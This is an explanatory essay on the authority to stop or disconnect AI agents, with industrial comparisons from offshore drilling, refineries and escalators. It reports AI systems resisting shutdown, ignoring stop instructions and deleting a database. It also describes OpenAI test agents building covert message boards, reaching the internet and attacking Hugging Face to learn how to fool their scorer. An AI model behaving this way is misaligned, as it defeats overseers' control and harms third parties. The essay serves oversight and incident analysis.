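# Cutting off an AI system without permission: authority, escalation and the ethics of acting beyond one's role

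## What disconnection without permission means

Disconnecting an AI system means taking away some or all of its access to the outside world, such as its passwords, its network connection or the money it can spend. A company may allow only a few named people to do this, even though other staff are technically able to. If one of those other staff members is the first to see the system doing harm, she has to decide whether to disconnect it without permission.

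Suppose that at 02:10 on a Saturday, an on-call engineer sees test agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) logging in to another company's server with a leaked password. She is able to revoke the agents' network credentials, but company policy allows only the infrastructure lead to do this, and the lead does not answer. Revoking all the credentials would cost $400,000 in lost work. Blocking only the agents' traffic out of the company's network would cost $20,000.

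An agent's *external authority* is everything it is permitted or able to do outside itself, as determined by its credentials, network access, tool permissions and spending limits. It includes abilities its owners never intended, such as access through a leaked password. What an agent can do may go far beyond what its owners meant it to do. In April 2026 Jeremy Crane, founder of the car-rental software firm PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent had deleted his live database in nine seconds after deciding on its own to fix a mismatched credential. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that the backups were also lost and systems stayed down for more than 30 hours. This is Crane's account, and others pointed out that user error might have contributed. Either way, hardly anyone could have cut the agent off in nine seconds, so disconnection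 by a person only helps against slower harm.

*Disconnection* is the removal of some or all of a system's external authority, whether or not the model keeps running. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) explains that this can work because a model only produces output. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and a conventional program with access to the email account sends the message. Revoking that program's credential or cutting its connection stops the emails, whatever the model goes on to produce. The credential is often an API key, a string of characters that identifies the agent to an outside service. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software firm AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key so that staff can tell which one is causing trouble. If many agents share a key, revoking it disconnects all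 of them, including those doing useful work.

An employee's *mandate* is the decisions that her role and the company's rules entitle her to make. Her *technical ability* is what her access lets her do, which may be more or less than her mandate. At 02:10 the engineer is able to disconnect the system but has no mandate to do so. The infrastructure lead has the mandate, but the engineer can't get a decision while the lead isn't answering.

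### Other ways of stopping an AI system

An agent that has been told to stop still has the authority it was given over external systems. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her personal computer, and it nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. In experiments reviewed by Perez, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were stylised, and nobody has real-world base rates for this behaviour.

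Shutting down the model takes it away from everyone who uses it and may not stop the harm. Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to tools and services, the server on which the agent's program runs, the servers on which the model runs, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. Disconnection happens mostly at the interfaces, and it can also fail, because a program that loses one tool may retry or find another route. Halting the agent at any of the six places does not undo messages already sent or payments already completed. In the invented case, revoking the credentials would cut off the agents' traffic, but the leaked password would still work for anyone who had it until the other company changed it.

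Perez describes several other measures from 2026 that people call "stopping AI". In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Withholding a release keeps a model from new users but does not affect copies already running inside the company. In April Anthropic froze some of its training environments. Such a pause stops a model from changing but does not restrict what existing models can access. OpenAI came closer to disconnection in August, when it put Astra into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access while continuing to develop it. On a far larger scale, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher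 and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI development and deployment.

An employee can also refuse to work. American law has recognised a right to refuse tasks that a worker reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. But refusal withdraws only her labour, and agents already running on a server can keep running without it.

### Allowed, unclear or forbidden

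Even when the rules allow an employee to disconnect a system, she has to judge whether the danger is real, and she may fail to act. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Anyone present could have pressed the stop button. Perez reports that surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. An employee who has permission, however, need not ask whether the decision is hers, and if she turns out to be wrong, her company can criticize her judgment but can't say she lacked the authority to act.

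In many workplaces the rules on disconnecting AI systems are missing or unclear. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the case of AI embedded in business software, where either the vendor or the customer's chief information officer might be the one to shut it off. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) finds that definitions of an AI incident are "inconsistent and unclear", that accountability is fragmented among the organisations involved, and that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only". Without clear rules, an employee has to guess what her superiors would want, and they will decide what the rules allowed after they know how things turned out. Two people may also each assume that disconnecting the system is the other's job.

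A rule that forbids the act is harder to set aside, because it may rest on reasons the employee cannot see. The infrastructure lead might know that other systems depend on the same credentials, or that the other company had agreed to the test. An engineer who breaks the rule because she is sure she is right also sets a precedent, which a colleague might later follow when he is sure but wrong. But whoever wrote the rule may not have considered a night when the lead does not answer. If the policy in the invented case does not name a deputy, it forbids the engineer to revoke the credentials but does not cover what she should do when the lead cannot be reached.

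Most of the difficulty is in the unclear and forbidden cases, because there the employee has to judge both whether the system is dangerous enough to disconnect and whether that decision is hers to make. Better evidence helps her answer the first question but may not help with the second. She can be certain that the agents are breaking into a server and still not be the person the company has chosen to act on it.

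### Changing the system and informing people

Revoking the credentials would be a *protective action*, an act that itself reduces a danger. Whistleblowing informs people about the danger, but the agents keep logging in until someone who has heard the report acts. The same is true of *escalation*, which means passing a concern to someone with the authority to decide on it. A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation.

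A mistaken report may waste a week of an investigator's time or damage a reputation, while a mistaken revocation loses $400,000 of work that an apology can't restore. The legal protections may differ too. Perez describes statutes in California and Connecticut that forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Those provisions concern reporting and may not cover an employee who also revokes the agents' credentials. She can do both, and if she disconnects the agents without telling anyone, her colleagues will have to work out why they were cut off.

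### Four questions about any stop

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a matter of engineering. He asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can technically be stopped (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence is enough (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). These questions are easy to answer for an escalator. There is a button, anyone present may press it, the hazard is visible, and a passer-by knows enough.

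These questions are much harder for the engineer. She has two technical options, one with much greater downsides than the other, and neither undoes the logins that have already happened. The lead has authority over the credentials. She can see a leaked password in use on a server that is not her company's, but it is unclear whether that is enough evidence or whether she must first rule out an agreed test. The question of whose knowledge counts may be the most awkward. She has seen the logins, but the policy allows a disconnection only once the lead has heard what she saw and agreed.

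Perez built the framework for lawmakers, but its four questions also apply reasonably well within a single firm, where the answer to "who may stop it" comes from a job description instead of a statute. He also worries about agents in ways that go beyond any one company's rules. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of an agentic system, and the system itself may corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it.

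### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

Perez also tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he started it in late 2018 because the aviation and nuclear power industries collect their failures systematically, while AI companies were repeating their own. Perez used the May 2026 version, which had 1,480 incidents, and set aside 80 to develop his coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

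In 972 of these cases, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A later patch or lawsuit does not count as a stop, and neither does withdrawing a system once the harm is complete. A security robot that ran into a small child at a California shopping mall in 2016 counts as unstopped, although the mall docked its robots within days. Of the 241 stops, 76 came from private decisions such as a developer withdrawing its product, 58 from government agencies, 41 from courts and 34 from platforms or infrastructure providers. Only 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

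The models also classified incidents by whether a stop would have been feasible, and classified none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it required was missing, and Perez sorted these by whether the missing element was legal authority or technology.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technical capacity missing | Legal share |
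|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

With fraud, deepfakes or biased scoring, the means to intervene usually existed, but nobody had clear authority to use them or to make others use them. With physical harm and agentic systems, the means were usually missing. The row for agentic systems is less relevant to the engineer's position than it might seem, since 23 of its 30 technical gaps involve vehicles or robots and only six involve software agents. Her agents have credentials that she can revoke. The study also uses "legal authority" to mean a power in law to carry out or compel a stop, which is different from an employee's mandate. If she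 did nothing and the break-in continued to its end, her case would probably belong among the 340 in which a stop was available and unused. The published results do not show how many of those cases involved somebody waiting for permission.

The coding deserves some caution. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement on feasibility was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, though this measure runs low when most cases fall into one category. The models disagreed in 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents over whether a stop had been available or merely possible. In the typical hard case, an operator could have switched off its own system, but nobody had the power to require it. Where no other rule settled such a case, Perez counted the stop as available,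 which works against his own thesis. He also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder ones, and changed the coding in five, so agreement between the models does not guarantee that the coding is correct.

The finding about legal authority is the less certain of the two main results. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases where legal authority was the missing element. A reader who thinks such content is mainly a detection problem would classify many of these cases as technical instead. The breakdown by type of harm was also exploratory and was not among Perez's preregistered hypotheses. The 80% figure is better supported. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 82.6% had no stop.

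That figure still covers only publicly reported failures. If an engineer blocked the outbound route in time and wrote it up on Monday, the episode would probably never enter the database, so the true share of dangerous episodes that somebody stops could be a good deal higher. Serious failures can also stay hidden from the public. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, and it has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both became known only after OpenAI's agents attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face that July.

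## How OpenAI staff saw a warning and let a test continue

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff had several chances to stop a test before its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On June 27, they traced a security alert to the agents. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop, and the attack began two weeks later.

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from a technical report OpenAI published on August 26. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents were not supposed to reach the open internet or talk to one another, but they could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages.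 In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another there, and agents in later tests used the same "message board". Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The table lists the points at which staff decided, or could have decided, whether to stop, and the element that seems to have been missing each time.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff did | What seems to have been missing |
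|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | Escalation |
| June 27 | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | Evidence of how far the agents had got, and perhaps a clear mandate |
| July 5 | Responders took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Nothing that a stop required |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests | Escalation of what other staff already knew |
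| July 11–13 | Nobody acted during the attack | Evidence |
| July 19–20 | Responders stopped the tests, then linked them to Hugging Face | Technical ability to stop all related work at once |

### The sighting in May and the alert in June

Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI has not said publicly which team this was or what it did next. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew about the internet access as far back as late May. More exactly, one team knew, and there is no sign that anyone with the power to stop the work also knew.

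On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, an automated search of a network for ways in. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test. They found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI reports that the on-call response staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required", but it does not explain why.

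The staff probably had the technical ability to stop the test, since there would be little point in advising on a stop that nobody could carry out. They more likely lacked evidence. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, but OpenAI describes finding signs of this only on July 5. The test may also have made the alert look less alarming than it was. ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an agent that scans a network during the test can look as if it is following instructions. This is a guess about what the staff were thinking, but anyone who monitors a hacking test will face the same difficulty. The engineer in the invented case has a similar problem, because she can't rule out that the other company agreed to the logins.

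Still, the responders had found agents communicating through a channel that nobody had given them and using a service meant for downloading packages to move through the network. Neither was part of the task. A cautious person could have paused the run on those two facts alone while someone found out how far the activity had gone.

It's less clear who had the authority to decide whether the test should stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the on-call staff determined it did not need to. OpenAI wrote that they "advised", which leaves open whether the decision belonged to them or to whoever was running the test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. That suggests the old rules were vague, though a company might promise the same after any serious incident.

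OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity when an alert is in the most severe category, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June 27 alert was real, and the responders had already traced it to the agents, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had been in that category.

### The stop on July 5 and the restart on July 7

The agents were so active that Artifactory failed late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found an administrator-level compromise, including a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened a security incident. No one seems to have had trouble carrying out this disconnection or getting permission for it. Dealing with a broken service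 that has an intruder's account on it is clearly part of an incident response team's job.

The weak point was OpenAI's decision to resume the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Over the previous two days, it had blocked the route by which the agents had gained administrator access and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed that it had fixed the problem. It had fixed the software flaw, but it had not dealt with its agents looking for such flaws and passing on what they found. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, explains that rebuilding Artifactory cleared the message board as a side effect. OpenAI therefore removed the board without its security leaders understanding what it was.

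The agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8, by UTC, and had a new message board that afternoon.

Stopping the test on June 27 would have ended one run and might have led someone to discover the administrator access a week earlier. But OpenAI did stop the agents on July 5, and the attack on Hugging Face still happened because the tests resumed before the right people had understood the first problem. The research model had also been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, so it may already have learned to look for both. A stop on June 27 would probably have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had used the pause to work out why the agents were communicating. OpenAI has not published who approved the restart or what that person had to check first.

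### The attack and the second stop

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

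Nobody at OpenAI knew about this, so nobody there decided to let it continue. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the alert might not have led staff to stop the agents, since an alert also reached staff on June 27 and the test continued.

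Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a machine underneath the test environment, and at 17:34 one of them solved the task it had originally been set.

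Accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI revoked credentials. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) uses a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of the revocation of affected credentials to July 19. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first revocation of agents' credentials to July 5, two weeks earlier. It lists stopping the runs under July 19 and its first containment measures under July 20.

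On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, they learned that the company had already replaced two of them while dealing with a break-in. OpenAI thus discovered that its agents were the intruders, and it said so publicly on July 21.

Stopping everything connected with the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29. It is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task. This suggests that in July its responders could stop the runs they knew about but had no quick way to find and stop the rest.

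### What the security leaders knew

By July 5, at least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board: the team that found it in late May and the responders who traced the alert on June 27. Yet OpenAI writes that the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when they handled the July outage. On the day the technical report came out, WIRED wrote that staff apparently had not escalated the discovery to the appropriate safety and security leaders. This was a natural inference from OpenAI's account, and WIRED did not claim to have a witness. Someone may have reported the board in a message that nobody read, or mentioned it as a curiosity in a report about something else.

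Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already written on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that there was "always room for improvement" and that this was obvious in hindsight. When WIRED asked why staff had not told him and other executives, an OpenAI spokesperson didn't answer the question, but repeated that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day says they "should have".

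Hindsight is a reasonable defence for the leaders who approved the July fixes, if nobody had told them about the board. It is weaker for the company as a whole, because the responders on June 27 had just found the board. They may not have realised how much it mattered, but there were already grounds for concern. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

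Some employees did escalate a related worry. On September 29, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The opening of their article appears in a post by Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees told the Times that no additional security measures followed. The reporters saw the messages. The warning was about monitoring in general, so no one could have known from it to stop a particular run. But monitoring failed in July, and in this case the concern had reached people with the power to act on it.

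These are two different failures of escalation. If staff don't pass on what they see, a company can set clearer rules about what to report and to whom. Such rules would not have helped the two employees who emailed the executives, because the executives were the right people to tell, and they declined to change anything.

### How much a single case can establish

The case is unusually well documented, with a timeline that is often exact to the minute. It shows that a warning can work as intended and still not lead to a stop. The tool raised an alert, and people investigated and identified the right agents, but the agents kept running. A company that only improves its alarms could end up in the same position.

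This one case can't show how often staff see a warning and let a test continue. The June 27 decision became public only because of what followed it. Staff at OpenAI and elsewhere have presumably seen similar alerts on other nights, let the test run and been right, without anyone publishing a report. Without knowing how often that happens, it's hard to tell whether the on-call staff made a bad judgment or a normal one that turned out badly. OpenAI also hasn't published what it would have lost by stopping the run.

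The evidence about June 27 also comes only from OpenAI, which has an interest in the matter. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The May sighting, the June advice and the decision to restart all fall outside that period or at its very edge. More may come out, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and attorneys general from 15 states have asked it to preserve evidence. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also turned an outside wiki into a message board, and that OpenAI did not say what it had known about this or when.

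The published accounts don't describe anyone who wanted to cut the agents off on June 27 but lacked permission. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the engineer in the invented case, who has seen enough to worry her but isn't allowed to act. It is better evidence about an earlier stage, when people who may well be allowed to stop a system don't think they need to.

### How Hugging Face responded

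Hugging Face had less information than OpenAI and acted sooner. On July 16 it described an attack by an autonomous agent system and said it did not yet know which model was behind it (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, it used a Chinese model in its defence because safety restrictions prevented commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic from analysing the attack. By the time OpenAI contacted it on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced credentials that the agents had stolen, so the old ones no longer worked.

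Hugging Face could do this without knowing who the intruder was or what the intruder wanted. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, later concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July, but that would not have been a reason to leave it connected. The servers and credentials belonged to Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company had a say in whether a stranger could keep using them. Hugging Face may have had internal rules about which staff could replace a credential, but it did not have to weigh the value of the intruder's work. OpenAI's staff had to weigh the value of the agents' work because the agents were theirs and the test had a purpose.

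Much of the damage came before the credentials changed, because the agents had taken under 13 hours to go from a single server process to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face could protect only its own systems, so the agents kept running inside OpenAI, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's clusters.

The same split exists in the invented case. The company whose server the agents are logging in to can change the leaked password without asking the engineer's employer. That would end the logins without losing any of the $400,000 of work, but the company has to know that the password has leaked. The agents could also still try somewhere else.

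### The agent in a safety director's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue's email agent ignored her instructions to stop. The computer and the inbox were her own, so she had complete authority to stop it without anyone's approval, but for a while she had no effective way to do so.

Revoking the agent's access to the email account would have been more reliable, but an owner has to know how to do that and do it while there are still emails left to save. Yue worked on AI safety at Meta, so lack of expertise probably doesn't explain what happened. Giving every employee permission to stop an agent may achieve little if the only method they know is typing an instruction.

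Landes describes an incident at Meta the following month in *Meta's AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident*. An internal agent posted incorrect technical advice on a company forum without anyone's approval. An engineer followed it and changed some settings, and for nearly two hours employees could see company and user data they had no right to see. A Meta spokesperson pointed out that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". Cutting off the agent would not have helped here either, because once the data was exposed, the access that someone needed to revoke belonged to employees.

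## Who may stop dangerous work in other industries

Long before anyone ran AI agents, oil companies, railways, airlines and nuclear plants had to decide who may stop dangerous work. They have assigned *stop authority*, the recognised right to halt or disconnect a system, in four main ways. Some decide separately who holds *restart authority*, the recognised right to let a halted system resume.

| Arrangement | Example | What an employee who sees danger may do | Main weakness |
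|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping needs permission from above | North Sea oil platforms in 1988, at least in practice | Ask and wait | The harm continues during the wait |
| Anyone may stop | US offshore oil and gas, Toyota's assembly lines | Stop the work | People hold back, or stop for no good reason |
| Anyone may recommend and an operator decides | California's refineries | Refuse her own task and urge the operator to shut down | The operator may misjudge the danger or not respond |
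| The person in charge may break rules in an emergency | Pilots, US nuclear plants | Tell the person in charge | That person may hesitate or be absent |

The employer in the invented case requires permission from above. Two offshore disasters show how that can go wrong.

### When stopping needs permission from above

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, exploded on the night of July 6, 1988. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Tartan and Claymore. At 10:20 p.m., about twenty minutes after the first explosion, the pipes carrying gas from Tartan failed. They released up to 33 tons of gas per second, which ignited at once, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Another gas pipeline then failed, and the debris destroyed a rescue boat 800 metres away and killed two rescuers. Hansard (1990), the record of Britain's Parliament, puts the death toll at 167 men.

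The crews on Tartan and Claymore could see the fire on Piper Alpha, but both platforms kept pumping. Human Factors 101 says they did so because the crews did not feel empowered to shut down production without instruction from shore. Lord Cullen's public inquiry heard that Claymore's manager kept the oil flowing while he tried to reach his superiors in Aberdeen, although a subordinate had urged him to stop. The managers may well have had the formal power to stop production themselves, but an employee who wrongly believes she needs permission will still wait for it.

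It's less clear how much harm the delay did. According to an unsigned account posted by moonmetrix, stopping the oil sooner would probably have helped, but trying to empty the gas pipelines would not have. All three platforms sent oil through a shared line to the terminal at Flotta, in Orkney, and the other two kept feeding that line for about an hour. Those two platforms could not have released enough gas in the time available. An anonymous account deserves some caution, but a contemporary engineering paper makes the point about gas plausible. Sylvester-Evans (1990) writes that the Claymore pipeline had been packed with gas to about 1,000 pounds per square inch a few days earlier. Closing the valve at Claymore's end would have left all of that gas in the pipe.

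According to the same account, the first explosions also cut communications among the platforms, which delayed the shutdown elsewhere. A rule that requires a call to shore is therefore likely to fail in the kind of emergency where people need an answer. The engineer in the invented case has the same problem on a smaller scale when the infrastructure lead doesn't pick up the phone.

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing eleven workers. The rig had an emergency disconnect system meant to seal the well and release the rig. The supervisor responsible for the underwater equipment testified to federal investigators that he had told the captain he was going to disconnect. The captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The chief engineer remembered the supervisor saying he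 needed permission, and someone on the bridge calling out that he could not disconnect without the offshore installation manager's approval. The manager, who had been injured in the explosion, then gave the order. The witnesses differ on whether the supervisor waited for it.

The rig's chain of command made this confusion more likely. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in charge in an emergency. Both conditions applied that night. Coast Guard investigators later criticised the arrangement and thought it might have affected the decision to disconnect.

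The disconnect system failed when the supervisor used it, probably because the explosions had already damaged its control lines, so a faster decision on the bridge might not have saved the rig. The episode shows that people waited for permission, or told others to wait, minutes after an explosion, but not that the wait caused the deaths.

An officer on the bridge also sent a distress call. By her account, reported in The Wall Street Journal, the captain rebuked her for doing it without his authority. A distress call changes nothing on the rig and does little harm if it turns out to be unneeded, so there was hardly any reason to make her ask first. The captain may have spoken under stress, but a crew that hears such a rebuke will probably be slower to call for help next time.

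### When anyone may stop

In 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, US regulators gave everyone on an offshore facility the right to stop dangerous work. The current federal rule, section 250.1930 of *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* (eCFR, 2026), gives any worker, including a contractor, the authority and responsibility, "without fear of reprisal", to stop work that creates an imminent danger. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work must make sure it stops in an orderly and safe way.

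Restarting work is much more restricted than stopping it. Only the person with *ultimate work authority*, the right to make final decisions about the facility, may decide that the danger is over, and someone must write down the decision. A junior worker can therefore stop a job that only the most senior person on board can restart. If the worker was wrong about the danger, the company loses the time it takes the senior person to check.

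Section 250.1931 deals with the kind of confusion that arose on the Deepwater Horizon. All personnel must know at all times who holds ultimate work authority, including when it passes to someone else. When several facilities are attached or working close together on one operation, one person must hold that authority over all of them.

Toyota's assembly lines use a narrower version of the same idea. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line usually keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area, then stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem, so the worker does not need to persuade anyone to stop it. In the invented case, by contrast, the agents keep logging in for as long as the lead is silent.

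Both systems depend on people using the authority they have, and people often don't. The riders at Davis station all had permission to stop the escalator. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that about 12 people walked past the trapped man before someone called the emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. According to Perez, two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. They were willing to help to some extent but did not use the control that would have stopped the escalator.

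General indifference to strangers is probably not the whole explanation. Perez cites Richard Philpot and colleagues' study of surveillance footage, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders at Davis may not have noticed the button or may have thought it was for staff. After the death, the Boston transit authority reminded the public that anyone can press it, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, and ran a campaign encouraging people to do so.

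In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the person just ahead pressed the button and that the rider injured a hand. The campaign may have made the difference, but the person who pressed the button was also right beside the accident, so comparing the two incidents can't show whether it did.

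Offshore workers get training that escalator riders lack. The company must explain the stop-work procedure to every new worker and review it at every safety meeting. But stopping work is socially harder for them, because they do it in front of colleagues who have to wait and a supervisor who has to explain the delay. A ban on reprisals may protect a worker's job without making the others any less annoyed. The regulation requires companies to keep records of stop-work training and reviews but not to count how often anyone stops work, so a company could keep perfect records without knowing whether its workers dare to use their authority.

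The other weakness is needless stops. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks, and put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Perez also notes that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. London's railway rules make it an offence to use an alarm without reasonable cause, but a penalty only works if someone can identify the offender, which may be impossible when anyone can press the button. A company can identify the person more easily, since its systems can record which employee revoked a credential.

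### When anyone may recommend and an operator decides

Ordinary employees at California's refineries have less power to stop work than offshore workers do. Under section 5189.1 of the state's workplace safety rules, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, every employee may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm. Employees may also recommend that the operator in charge of a unit partly or completely shut down a process, but that operator, who must be qualified, makes the decision. The employer must document both the recommendations and the shutdowns.

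California adopted the rule in 2017, after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, near San Francisco. Investigators had serious concerns about how Chevron managed safety. The United Steelworkers union says the fire endangered 19 workers and led 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026).

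The rule's text gives most employees only the right to recommend shutting down a process, though in the same document the union describes the rule as letting employees shut one down when they see dangerous conditions. A worker who sees a leak and can't convince the operator to act can refuse to go near it, but the process keeps running.

This arrangement makes sense where the person who notices a danger may not know how to stop the process safely. A maintenance worker can see vapour coming from a pipe without knowing what closing the valve will do elsewhere. The operator is more likely to know, and is on site and in charge of one unit, so the worker has someone nearby to ask. The employer also has to document each recommendation, so there is a record if the operator ignores one.

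Experience can mislead even qualified operators. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. on November 15, 2014. The staff thought the cause was a familiar problem with liquid they believed was mostly water. The liquid was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. The on-call staff at OpenAI may have made the same kind of mistake when they let the hacking test continue.

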